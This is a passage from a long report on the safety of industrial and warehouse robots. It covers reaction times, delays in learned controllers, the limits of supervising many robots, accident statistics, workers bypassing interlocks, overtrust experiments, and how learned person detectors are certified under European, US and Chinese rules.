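The figures are rough, since none of these experiments used a robot as fast as 1 metre per second and people may notice a faster one sooner. But the differences are large enough to matter in the warehouse aisle, where the worker steps out only a few metres ahead of the cart. Her colleague might press the button in time if he happens to be looking at her and has his hand beside it.

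A worker may do better to step back than to look for a stop button, but people don't always leave themselves enough room. In an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi, which Helander and Karwan describe, students stood as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. When the arm moved at 14 cm per second, the median distance was 1.3 cm, which the arm would cover in less than 0.1 seconds. At 46 cm per second, the median was 19.5 cm, which left about 0.4 seconds. The students therefore had less time to escape the slower arm. Helander and Karwan warn that students in a laboratory may take risks that robot operators would not, but a low speed doesn't protect people who respond to it by standing closer.

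### Commands that wait inside the machine

A robot may take time to act on a command. A wireless stop that tolerates a fifth of a second of radio silence can add half a metre to the separation distance in the example. Software that learns while it works may add a further delay if it finishes updating its estimates before it checks for new input. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* compared an ordinary learning method with one designed to react before it learns. Four people pressed a button to stop a robot arm before it crushed an egg, and the researchers added a 50-millisecond delay to imitate a long learning step. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 cm in that time.

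Many learned controllers have a longer delay because they commit to many actions at once. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes how a controller's model generates a block of future actions, called an action chunk, from one observation. The robot carries out the first part of the block, then switches to a new one. Planning in blocks saves computing time and keeps the motion consistent.

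The time it takes to generate a block of actions is called the inference delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) includes network communication in this delay, which matters if the model runs on a computer outside the robot. Engineers can make the robot wait for each new block, but then it stalls between blocks. They can also have the model generate the next block while the robot continues with the old one. This keeps the robot moving, but for the next fraction of a second it follows a plan made before the latest observation.

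Suppose a controller carries out 50 actions a second and switches to a new block of actions after every 25, or every half second. The model takes 0.1 seconds to generate a block, so it starts 0.1 seconds before each switch. If a worker says "not that one" just after the model has received its latest observation, the instruction cannot affect the block being generated. The model starts the next block half a second later and finishes it 0.1 seconds after that, so the arm responds after 0.6 seconds, not counting the time needed to recognise the speech. At 250 mm per second, the arm has moved 15 cm by then, which may be enough to drop the item into the wrong bin.

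Switching blocks more often shortens the longest wait, which falls to 0.3 seconds if the robot switches every 10 actions. It can't fall below 0.2 seconds, or twice the inference delay, because a model that handles one block at a time can't start on the next until it has finished the last. A longer inference delay raises that minimum, and *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that the delay will grow as models become larger and developers run them remotely or on small onboard computers.

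Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address the effects of this delay. Real-time chunking, the method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, starts generating each block early and steers it to agree with the block still in progress. As *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) explains, the steering is strongest for the actions the robot will carry out while the model is still computing, and then fades. That paper instead proposes training the model to continue smoothly from the previous block. Because the robot starts a new block some time after the model observes the scene, *FutureRTC* has the model anticipate that later moment.

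These methods should make the robot's motion smoother and easier to follow, but they don't make it respond sooner to a new instruction. Steering the new block towards the old one may even slow the response, because a worker who corrects the robot wants the new block to differ. Anticipation doesn't solve this either, because a model may predict where its own arm will be in 0.1 seconds but can't predict that somebody is about to say "stop".

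A stop command should therefore not wait for a new block. The simple controller that passes each action to the motors can discard the rest of the block and brake as soon as the command arrives. In the example, this removes up to 0.6 seconds of delay without changing the model. An emergency stop that cuts the power never has this delay.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The laboratory times also apply only if somebody is paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the work they do worst. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and ask an operator to watch for the failures they couldn't foresee. But research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A more reliable robot gives its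 supervisor less to notice, so she is more likely to miss a failure.

The model in Helander and colleagues' paper helps explain why. A worker who sees an odd movement has to decide whether it is dangerous. If dangerous movements are rare and needless stops are costly, it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence before pressing the button. In their experiment, at least one movement in ten was an error. On an arm that errs once in 100,000 movements, the prior odds that an odd movement is dangerous are about 10,000 times lower. Helander and colleagues add that pressure to keep the production line moving can raise the threshold for pressing too far. Some workers will then press too late or not at all.

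Bainbridge also pointed out that operators who seldom control a machine lose the skill to do so, and that they need time to understand a situation before they can take over. For failures that develop too quickly for a person to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If none was possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

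The problem grows with the number of machines. Suppose the supervisor upstairs watches 20 carts by switching cameras every three seconds, so she sees each cart once a minute. The scanner has failed on a cart moving at 1 metre per second, and a worker crouches 5 metres ahead of it to tie his shoe. With the slow reaction of 1.42 seconds, the supervisor has to see him within the first 3.3 seconds to stop the cart in time. The chance that the right camera comes up in that time is about 10%. With five carts, the chance is about 40%.

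Both figures are optimistic because they leave out any dangers she sees but fails to notice and any delay in the video. If the picture and her command together take half a second to cross the network, the cart travels another half metre. The distances are far greater for heavy vehicles. A driverless mine truck at 40 km/h would cover 16 metres in 1.42 seconds, before the brakes began to work.

A single command that stops every cart would save the supervisor from having to find the right one. But it would also halt 19 carts that were endangering nobody, so she would probably hesitate before using it.

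Estimates of how many robots one person can manage usually measure something else. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work unattended (its neglect time) and how long a person then needs to attend to it (the interaction time):

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

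If each robot works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can in theory manage 11. But this leaves her no spare time, and it works only if the robots take turns. In a standard queueing model where both times vary randomly around those averages, about four out of five requests arrive while she is busy with another robot, and the average wait is about two minutes. That may be acceptable for a robot that has dropped a box and is standing still, but not for one that is moving towards somebody. A company that staffs its control room this way can expect help with stuck robots, but shouldn't count on the same person to prevent collisions.

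### Choosing a stop for the time available

An automatic protective stop is the only reliable way to prevent contact at close range, and it works only if engineers have measured its delays on the actual installation and kept the full separation distance clear. An enabling switch is the best human-operated device for close work because the hand is already on it. Participants in the Japanese experiment also only had to release a button, but their slower reactions show that the switch reliably prevents contact only if the robot is slow or the person has left enough room.

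The red button can prevent an injury when the danger builds over several seconds, as when a load slowly slips. More often, it ends a danger that has already begun. It can keep an arm from striking a second time or a cart from dragging somebody along, and even after a two-second delay it may still prevent the worst harm. A remote pause works for clearing an aisle before anyone enters it. Spoken corrections can save a misplaced item if the robot is slow enough.

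Little is known about how long people take to stop a robot in a real workplace. *A Comprehensive Narrative Review of Abrupt Movements in Human–Robot Interaction* (Di Vincenzo, Digo and colleagues, 2026) found 13 relevant studies of industrial arms. Only two examined how people react after an abrupt robot movement. One measured mental stress during handovers, and the other used virtual reality to test ways to restore trust. None of the 13 had validated its methods in a real workplace.

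A factory could get better figures by staging harmless errors without warning. A lightweight cart with soft bumpers might drift out of its lane once every few weeks while people did their normal jobs. Cameras and the cart's own log would record when the error began, when somebody pressed a button and when the cart came to a stop. Researchers should report the slowest reactions as well as the average, since the separation distance has to cover them. They should also count the errors nobody noticed, which an average reaction time leaves out. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* was designed to record such misses.

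In a simpler test, makers of learned controllers could give a new instruction at random moments during a block of actions, measure how long the arm takes to change course, and publish the longest delay. Buyers could then work out how far the arm would travel before responding to a correction.

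## Do workplaces keep and use their safeguards?

A scanner that can stop a cart in time protects nobody while it is switched off. When engineers calculate how often a safeguard will fail, they assume that somebody has installed it and left it connected. Most accident records contain too little detail to check that assumption.

### What the accident records contain

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied non-fatal accidents using the severe-injury reports that employers send to OSHA. The largest collection is in Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, where most claims are for minor injuries.

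| | US deaths | US severe injuries | Ohio compensation claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1992–2017 | 2015–2022 | 2001–2020 |
| Cases | 41 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | 1,076 |
| Fixed robots | 34 (83%) | 54 (70%) | 937 (87%) |
| Mobile robots | 7 (17%) | 23 (30%) | 64 (6%) |
| Typical harm | Robot struck or crushed the worker | Fixed: lost fingers, broken heads and torsos. Mobile: broken legs and feet | Cuts, bruises and sprains |

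At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance on the robot. The true number may be higher, because Layne had to rely on short descriptions that often left out the task. Seventeen of the 24 descriptions named the specific job, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. If maintenance made up a tenth of the hours people spent near robots, an hour of it was about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work near them.

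In the Ohio claims, by contrast, industrial mechanics filed only 5%, compared with 11% for welders and 10% for people who move materials. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. Production workers may therefore suffer most of the minor injuries, while deaths are concentrated in maintenance. Job titles can't confirm this, since a welder may also clear jams.

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues could count how many accidents involved a failed stop or a bypassed safeguard. Ten of the 41 death descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain, but this doesn't show whether the safeguard was working. In Ohio, 150 claims involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one, and the other 590 descriptions didn't contain enough information to tell. The share of claims involving a caged robot could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 69%. "Uncaged" also doesn't mean that somebody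 had removed a fence, since the employer may have chosen another form of protection.

Full investigations are more informative, but there are few of them. Layne summarises four deaths that NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, or its state partners investigated. One worker entered a die-casting robot's cell without shutting it down. Another was struck after a light sensor tripped by accident. A third was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle, and a fourth was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted.

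In all four cases, the robot still had power and nobody had locked it out. To lock out a machine, a worker disconnects its power and padlocks the switch so that neither a colleague nor a sensor can restart it. An emergency stop would probably not have saved these people, because the robot seemed to be standing still until it hit them. Locking out the robot would have worked, but that safeguard depends entirely on somebody using it.

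One Ohio claim shows a different problem, a safeguard that was dangerous to reach. A worker had to put his hand in front of a wheel to use a safety switch under an automated cart, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

Better stops would not have prevented every accident in these records. In 202 of the Ohio claims the robot had no power at the time, and almost a third of all claims were for strains or falls.

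### What the records leave out

All three counts are too low. The US census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". He thinks he might have found more deaths with other terms, such as "manipulator".

The severe-injury reports cover only the 32 states and territories under federal OSHA authority and omit the 22 that run their own programmes, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. Michigan, one of the 22, ties with Ohio for the most robot deaths in Layne's count. Employers also write the reports themselves, and an employer who had let workers bypass a gate switch would have little reason to mention it.

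Ohio's compensation system excludes most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. That may be one reason for the low share of mobile robots, since big warehouse operators would be missing. Suresh and colleagues add that some workers don't file a claim because they fear retaliation.

These gaps make trends hard to interpret. Ohio's robot claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they lacked the reliable employee counts needed to calculate injury rates. The drop might partly reflect fewer people working in manufacturing or more employers insuring themselves. US deaths stayed at seven to nine in each five-year period while yearly installations worldwide grew about eightfold, so the risk per robot has probably fallen.

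Counts from different countries are even harder to compare. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. That is about 34 a year, compared with about ten a year in the US severe-injury reports, although the US is a far larger country. The difference probably depends as much on what each system records and how many robots each country uses as on how carefully people use them.

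Accident forms would be much more useful if they also recorded whether there was a safeguard, whether it was working, whether anyone had bypassed it, and whether anyone had locked out the power. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed reports, and Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. Many safety controllers could also log when a safeguard is inactive, so investigators wouldn't need to rely on anyone's memory.

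### Two deaths in Michigan

The first recorded US death caused by a robot occurred in 1979, when a robot arm that fetched parts from storage struck Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. According to Layne, the robot kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. The robot evidently could not detect that it had hit a person.

Robot sensors have improved greatly since then, but a worker can still end up within reach of a robot that isn't safely shut down. Ronald Adams, a repairman in his early sixties, was fatally injured in April 2025 at the carmaker Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. WDIV's *Employee dies after workplace accident at Stellantis plant in Monroe County* (2025) reports that a machine injured him just before 1:30 a.m. and that he died in hospital. The state's safety agency, MIOSHA, opened an investigation.

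More detail comes from his widow's lawsuit. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian article relaying the Detroit News's account of the court documents, describes a crew refitting the plant for a new engine. Adams was working on a large machine that washes engine parts, and a robot arm carried parts to and from it. Two colleagues left him there while they took a break. One returned a few minutes later and found that the arm had pinned Adams against the conveyor.

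The suit alleges that the plant lacked proper guards and safe working procedures. Much of it concerns an interlock, a safety device that should have stopped the machinery from running while someone was working on it. The family alleges that this device had been "electronically bypassed" with a special key, and that this let Adams reach the washer while the arm was not in a safe mode. His lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself.

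The washer's supplier, Fives Cinetic, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. The judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the case, but that ruling doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. Two days before the accident, a worker had reported that the robot system moved while it was in a test mode, which might point to a different cause.

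If someone had turned off the interlock, as alleged, it gave no protection, whatever its reliability rating. The control system may also have been at fault if the robot moved when its control mode should have prevented it.

The bypass may not have been an isolated act. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site that has campaigned over the death, reports that workers allege such keys were widely used at Dundee. They also said that the refit was more than a year behind schedule and that people were skipping safety procedures to restart production. The source is partisan, and in July 2025 MIOSHA told the site that its investigation was still open.

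### How common bypassing is

The best-known survey of bypassing dates from 2006. The federation of German accident insurers reported that workers bypassed about 37% of the safeguards on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. It linked about a quarter of the accidents on those machines to bypassing. Workers bypassed safeguards mostly because they slowed the work down, blocked the view, or made a necessary job such as setting up the machine difficult or impossible.

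These figures are estimates from a questionnaire, and most of the machines were not robots, so 37% is not a reliable rate for robot cells in 2026. But the reasons still apply. A mechanic looking for a fault often has to watch the machine move, which he can't do if a gate switch stops everything when he steps inside.

Safety engineers used to treat bypassing safeguards mainly as misconduct. Designers following ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, instead look for reasons someone would want to bypass an interlock and remove those reasons where they can.

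Suppose a robot arm jams eight times a shift. Clearing each jam takes three minutes with the gate switch active, mostly for resetting and restarting, but only 20 seconds with the switch bypassed. The bypass saves the worker about 21 minutes a shift, which could determine whether she meets her target.

A better stop can remove most of that saving. If the arm goes into a monitored standstill and resumes by itself once she has left, clearing the jam might take 40 seconds, and defeating the switch would save her less than three minutes a shift. The mechanic who needs to see the robot move could use a slow mode with an enabling switch. Training and discipline may still be necessary, but workplaces need to rely on them much less when the safe way of working is almost as quick.

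### Why nuisance stops lead to bypassing

Nuisance stops give workers another reason to bypass a safeguard, because they make it look broken. Suppose the scanner on the warehouse cart stops it 30 times a day, and one stop in 3,000 prevents a collision. A worker nearby could go five months without seeing a stop that mattered. She might not recognise it either, since the cart halts in much the same way for a person in danger as for a strip of loose wrapping.

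The people around the cart then trust the scanner too little, because nearly all of its stops seem pointless, and trust the cart too much, because it has never hit anyone. But the cart has a clean record partly because of the scanner. If the navigation software misses one person in 10,000, and ten workers each meet the cart 20 times a day, it will miss someone about five times a year. Workers would experience those misses as five more annoying stops if the scanner were on, but would have to jump out of the way if it were off.

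Even a short bypass can leave people unprotected for longer than all the failures that engineers plan for. The emergency stop that Hauke and colleagues analysed has 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If a gate switch's circuit is equally reliable, the plant runs 6,000 hours a year, and a fault goes unnoticed until an annual test, the expected time without protection is about 1.6 hours a year. Bypassing the switch for a single eight-hour shift leaves people unprotected for about five times as long.

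It can therefore be safer to choose a slightly less sensitive safeguard that people will leave on:

| | Very sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a dangerous approach | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Share of the time that workers bypass it | 5% | 1% |
| Dangerous approaches with no protection | 5.1% | 1.5% |

These numbers are invented, and a designer couldn't use the argument to make the separation distance shorter than the standard requires. The argument applies to choices such as how long a scanner waits before treating a speck of dust as a person. The designers of the F-16's crash-avoidance system made a similar choice.

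Graded responses should help for the same reason, since workers gain little by disabling a safeguard that only slows the cart. But the accident records don't show how often nuisance stops led to an injury. The link is plausible because of the reasons workers give and the time they save by disabling safeguards, but this evidence doesn't show how large the effect is.

A bypass also endangers people who had no part in it. A temporary worker or a cleaner will normally assume that a gate switch works. Temporary workers in factories accounted for 98 of the Ohio claims, about 9% of the total. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often know the workplace less well and have had too little safety training. These workers would also have been among the last to learn that a safeguard was off, but the claims don't show how many had relied on one that was.

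### Experiments on too much trust and too little

People may take risks around robots because they trust them more than the robots' record justifies. Laboratory experiments test this explanation. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room, and the robot guided half of them badly. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot directed people to an exit they hadn't used before.

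All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. In a further test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

With 26 out of 26, the true rate among similar people in that situation is probably above 89%. But the participants had to decide quickly in an unfamiliar building, and some may have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. A factory worker, by contrast, knows where the exits are and has seen the same robot every day for months.

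Errors can also damage trust. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After each mistake, the robot offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials worked worst.

The two experiments measured different things, though their results appear to conflict. Robinette and colleagues recorded what people did, while Esterwood and Robert asked people what they thought of the robot. Someone can rate a robot as unreliable and still follow it when there is no time to think. Doubting a robot also doesn't guarantee that anyone will step in, as Wang and colleagues found when people left an incompetent robot arm's mistakes uncorrected.

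Later work has not established how questionnaire answers relate to what people actually do. Heron and Lau's 2026 pilot experiment found that participants trusted an encouraging robot more, but it used puzzles, so it can't show whether anyone would put a hand in front of a moving robot arm.

Trust measured in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of what people will do on a shop floor. None of these experiments followed its participants into a workplace. Most lasted less than a working day, whereas the over-familiarity that OSHA warns about develops over months of uneventful work. They also left out production targets and the example set by colleagues. A worker who reaches into a cell without locking it out may trust the robot, but she may also distrust it and be in a hurry, or think that someone else has cut the power.

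Researchers could separate these explanations by asking workers how much they trust a particular robot, then comparing the answers with the safety controller's log of how often people enter the robot's space without a lockout. If the two are unrelated, changing workers' trust in the robot will do little for safety, and the employer should look at its schedules instead.

That form should include a separate question about trust in the safeguard. A worker who ignores a scanner because it has repeatedly stopped the cart for no good reason needs a scanner that is usually right, or at least an explanation of what set it off, rather than a warning about over-trusting robots.

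### Pressure before the robot leaves the factory

Schedules can also weaken a safeguard before any customer receives the robot. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that the company dropped a project to certify the robot's emergency stop and dismissed him after he warned managers that the robots could seriously injure people. Figure AI rejects his claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

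The lawsuit is one side's account, so it can't show how common such decisions are. It describes a different failure from the one alleged at Dundee. A worker who bypasses an interlock is bypassing a device that somebody has tested. If a maker never finishes certifying the emergency stop, the customer doesn't know how reliable it is, and no amount of care in the workplace can make up for that.

Commercial pressure doesn't prove that a company cut corners, and a project may end for good reasons. For example, a maker might redesign the emergency stop and certify the new version instead. Customers can check for themselves without waiting for a court ruling. Before a humanoid arrives, they can ask for its emergency stop certificate and confirm that it covers the version they are buying. They can also ask what the robot does after somebody presses the button.

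## Can a learned system be given a safety function?

A certificate for an emergency stop covers buttons, relays and a safety controller. On a robot that works without barriers, the decision to stop may instead depend on a neural network that detects people in camera images. The network then performs a safety function, so someone has to show that it is reliable enough. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can do that yet.

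### Wrong with nothing broken

The performance level is based on dangerous failures per hour, a measure that suits relays because they wear out. A manufacturer can switch a batch of relays on and off until they fail, then estimate how long others of the same type will last.

A person detector can fail even when every part of it works. The camera delivers a sharp image and the processor runs the network correctly, but the network misclassifies a crouching worker as a sack of packing material. A self-test would find no fault, and a second copy of the network wouldn't help because it would make the same mistake on the same image.

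Functional-safety standards cover design errors. Engineers control these with written specifications, reviews and tests, which works well for a rule such as "brake if anything is closer than 1.3 metres". But nobody can write a complete description of what a person looks like in pixels, which is why developers train person detectors on examples. A laser scanner avoids this difficulty because it only has to detect an object of a given size and darkness at a given distance, not recognise a person. Testers can check this with a dark rod.

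The IEEE study group on humanoids came to a similar view. Prather and Keller report that failures per hour describe individual components well, but a success rate better measures what a whole robot does. A robot's behaviour can be dangerous even if none of its parts has failed.

### A miss every 100 days

Suppose that 1,000 times a day, somebody at a busy crossing comes close enough to a cart that it should slow down or stop. Even if the cart's detector misses only one person in 100,000, it will miss somebody about once every 100 days.

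If the cart runs day and night, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, or roughly 400 times the highest rate PL d allows. To stay within PL d, the detector could miss only about one person in 42 million. The comparison is rough, since a broken relay stays broken until someone repairs it, while the detector will probably see the next person. But it shows how far a very good detector can be from what engineers expect of a safety function.

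The average also doesn't show which people the detector misses. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves somebody crouching, and the detector misses one in ten of those people but nobody else. Its overall miss rate is still one in 100,000. People who crouch beside robots are often clearing a jam or looking for a fault, and more than half of the US robot deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance.

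Another safeguard has to catch each person the detector misses. On the cart, this would normally be the laser scanner, which stops the wheels for any object in the cart's path. If the scanner also misses one person in 100,000, and its misses are independent of the detector's, both will miss the same person about once in 27,000 years.

The scanner and the detector will probably fail in some of the same situations, though. Many scanners sweep a flat plane close to the floor. A worker who sits on a rack beam with her feet up and leans into the aisle may be above that plane, in a posture that is rare in the network's training data. If the scanner misses 1% of the people the detector misses, both will miss the same person about once every 27 years on one cart, and about once every 100 days across a fleet of 100 carts.

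After that, the remaining measures can only limit the harm, such as a low speed and a soft bumper that stops the cart on contact. A colleague may help by pressing the emergency stop, but seldom in time. A humanoid has fewer of these fallbacks, since it can't simply brake and a bumper at shin height won't protect anyone from its arms.

### What carmakers do about it

Makers of automated cars faced the same problem earlier. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for some situations. Engineers look for those situations, then change the system or restrict where it may operate. They also test to find dangerous situations nobody has thought of.

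For the cart, the list might include people who crouch, people behind plastic wrap, and low sun through a loading door. The company could train the detector on more images of crouching workers, add a second type of sensor to detect people behind the wrap, and limit the cart to walking speed near the door in the evening. Then it would run the cart in real aisles to find out what was missing from the list.

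Prather and Keller want this kind of analysis for humanoids, mainly for balance, because whether a robot recovers from a push depends on its posture and the floor. They also apply it to perception. The analysis would supplement the existing calculation. Carmakers use ISO 21448 together with ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics. A robot maker would likewise still need a performance level for its cameras, processors and wiring.

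Somebody also has to decide how many missed detections are acceptable. The study group complains that requirements for detecting people near collaborative robots are "not even close to defining a target success rate". Without a target, one assessor could approve a detector and another could reject it on the same test results.

### What the certificates cover

Several companies have announced safety certificates or inspections for robots that use AI. The announcements can give the impression that an outside body has approved the AI itself.

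In February 2026, the American company Mantis Robotics announced what it calls the first certified high-speed industrial arm that works without a fence (*MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, 2026). SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing firm, certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems. Mantis says all of the arm's safety features meet PL d.

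The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second and reach 90 cm, so at top speed it could cover its full reach in less than a tenth of a second. It therefore has to slow down before anyone is within reach. Built-in sensors measure how far away objects are, and the arm adjusts its speed to that distance.

Mantis Robotics attributes the result to "proprietary Physical AI" but doesn't specify whether the certified safety functions include any learned software. They may not need it, because a sensor that measures distance can slow the arm for any approaching object without recognising it as a person. The certificate is therefore good evidence that an arm can run fast without a fence, but weak evidence that a learned detector can pass certification.

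Nvidia's Halos programme deals with AI more directly. Knutsson's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system* describes an Nvidia laboratory that inspects robots and other products built on Halos and prepares them for certification. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory's programme, but outside firms such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions issue the certificates. That separation matters because Nvidia benefits when products built on its computers pass.

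Agility is using this route for Digit. It is building Nvidia's computer and basic safety software into its own system for detecting people. Before final certification, the two companies plan to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against two functional-safety standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, and a technical report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The technical report is only guidance.

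| Product | What an outside firm has done | Does it cover learned detection of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis MR-1 arm | SGS Fimko certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 | Unclear, and the arm may not use any |
| Nvidia's Halos Core software | TÜV SÜD certified it to ISO 26262, the car-electronics standard | No, it supports basic operating functions |
| Nvidia's IGX Thor computer, Halos OS and sensor link | TÜV Rheinland began inspecting whether they are ready for certification | No, they are a platform for other companies' detectors |
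| Agility's Digit | Final certification was still to come when Halos was launched | It should, since Agility plans to submit its AI components |

A certified platform can help ensure that the detector's program runs on time and that other software can't corrupt its memory. But a program that runs correctly may still misclassify a crouching worker as a sack.

Digit's certificate would be the most informative of these if Agility publishes what it covers. The earlier US approval of Digit doesn't help here because that robot worked behind a barrier. A useful certificate for Digit 5 would state how often the detector may miss someone and which postures and lighting conditions the assessors tested.

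### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current machinery rules on 20 January 2027. Its requirements on stopping apply whether or not a machine uses AI, and those for emergency stops closely resemble ISO 13850. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once somebody gives the command. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors. If it needs to keep the power on for operational reasons, it must monitor that it stays stopped.

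The regulation adds three requirements for autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour", its term for systems that use machine learning. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Learning also must not change the settings of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard. These rules limit the machine's behaviour but do not require its motion to be predictable.

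Autonomous mobile machines must meet further requirements. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from Europe's farm-machinery industry, explains that a robot must travel in a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it or move it to a safe position. That function has to alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need attention, but the warehouse cart can't send an alert about a worker it hasn't detected.

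Most robot makers may assess their own products, but the strictest rule in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess six categories. One category is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A cart with an ordinary laser scanner and a learned route planner would normally not need outside assessment, but it would if the maker replaced the scanner with a learned person detector.

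It is not settled whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. A fixed program isn't "self-evolving" in the ordinary sense, but Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that training itself creates the unpredictability that worries regulators, and that this unpredictability remains after learning stops. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components would need the outside assessment. Intertek sells such services, so it benefits from the broad reading, but its argument is sound, because a frozen network can misclassify a crouching worker just as easily as one that is still learning.

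### What changed in 2026

Until this summer, the EU's AI Act was also due to apply in full to many of these systems. Its Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. It also calls for the people overseeing the system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to a robot's learned safety component. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says the change was long contentious and came at short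 notice.

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months before the new AI requirements have to take effect. During that time, makers will still have to meet the regulation's own rules, including the outside assessment. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the regulation yet. In the meantime, the omnibus allows makers to use standards written for the AI Act. If none is available, the maker and its assessor have to work out for themselves what proof is sufficient.

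Agility plans to offer Digit 5 to a few customers in the first half of 2027. Any unit first sold in the EU after 20 January will come under the new regulation. If learned software detects the people around the robot, an outside body will probably have to assess that software.

The omnibus also clarified which AI counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Software used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. The cart's route planner normally wouldn't count, but the software that keeps a humanoid upright probably would, even if the maker considers it ordinary walking software.

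### The United States and China

The United States has no comparable requirement for an outside body to approve a robot's learned safety component before sale. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. It enforces employers' general duties, such as guarding machines, locking out their power and protecting workers from recognised serious hazards. The American robot standard, R15.06, is voluntary, although it can help show what a careful employer should have done.

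*Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, a comparison in the trade publication Robot Today, explains that the American standard requires an assessment of each application, not just the robot, so a new task or workplace needs a new assessment. The integrator is mainly responsible for the assessment, and the standard doesn't regulate how developers trained the robot's AI. A small integrator may therefore have to judge a detector it didn't train, without the maker's test results.

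China has concentrated on the robot itself. In February 2026 its industry ministry released HEIS, a national system of standards for humanoids and other robots that run on AI. According to Robot Today, the system grades a robot's intelligence on a five-level scale, and the grade stays with the robot wherever it works. HEIS also covers the data and models behind the robot's software, from collecting the data to running the finished model. Its rules for particular uses focus on how well the robot completes its tasks.

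Measuring task success is closer to what the IEEE group wants than counting failures per hour. But a robot can pack 99.9% of orders correctly and still fail to detect a person kneeling in front of it, so neither a high grade nor a good task record would show that its detector is safe. The grade also has no standing in the United States, where an integrator would have to assess the robot as if it were uncertified.

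A person detector needs checks on both its training and the site where the robot will work, because its miss rate depends on its training data and on the people, clothing and lighting at the site. The Chinese rules come closest to requiring the training check, and the American rules come closest to requiring the site check. The European rules could require both, depending on what the Commission adds by 2028.

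### The best case on each side

Engineers who want to keep learned software out of safety functions can argue that most robots don't need it there. A learned detector that slows a cart early doesn't need to be as reliable as a safety function, as long as it can't prevent the cart's scanner from stopping it.

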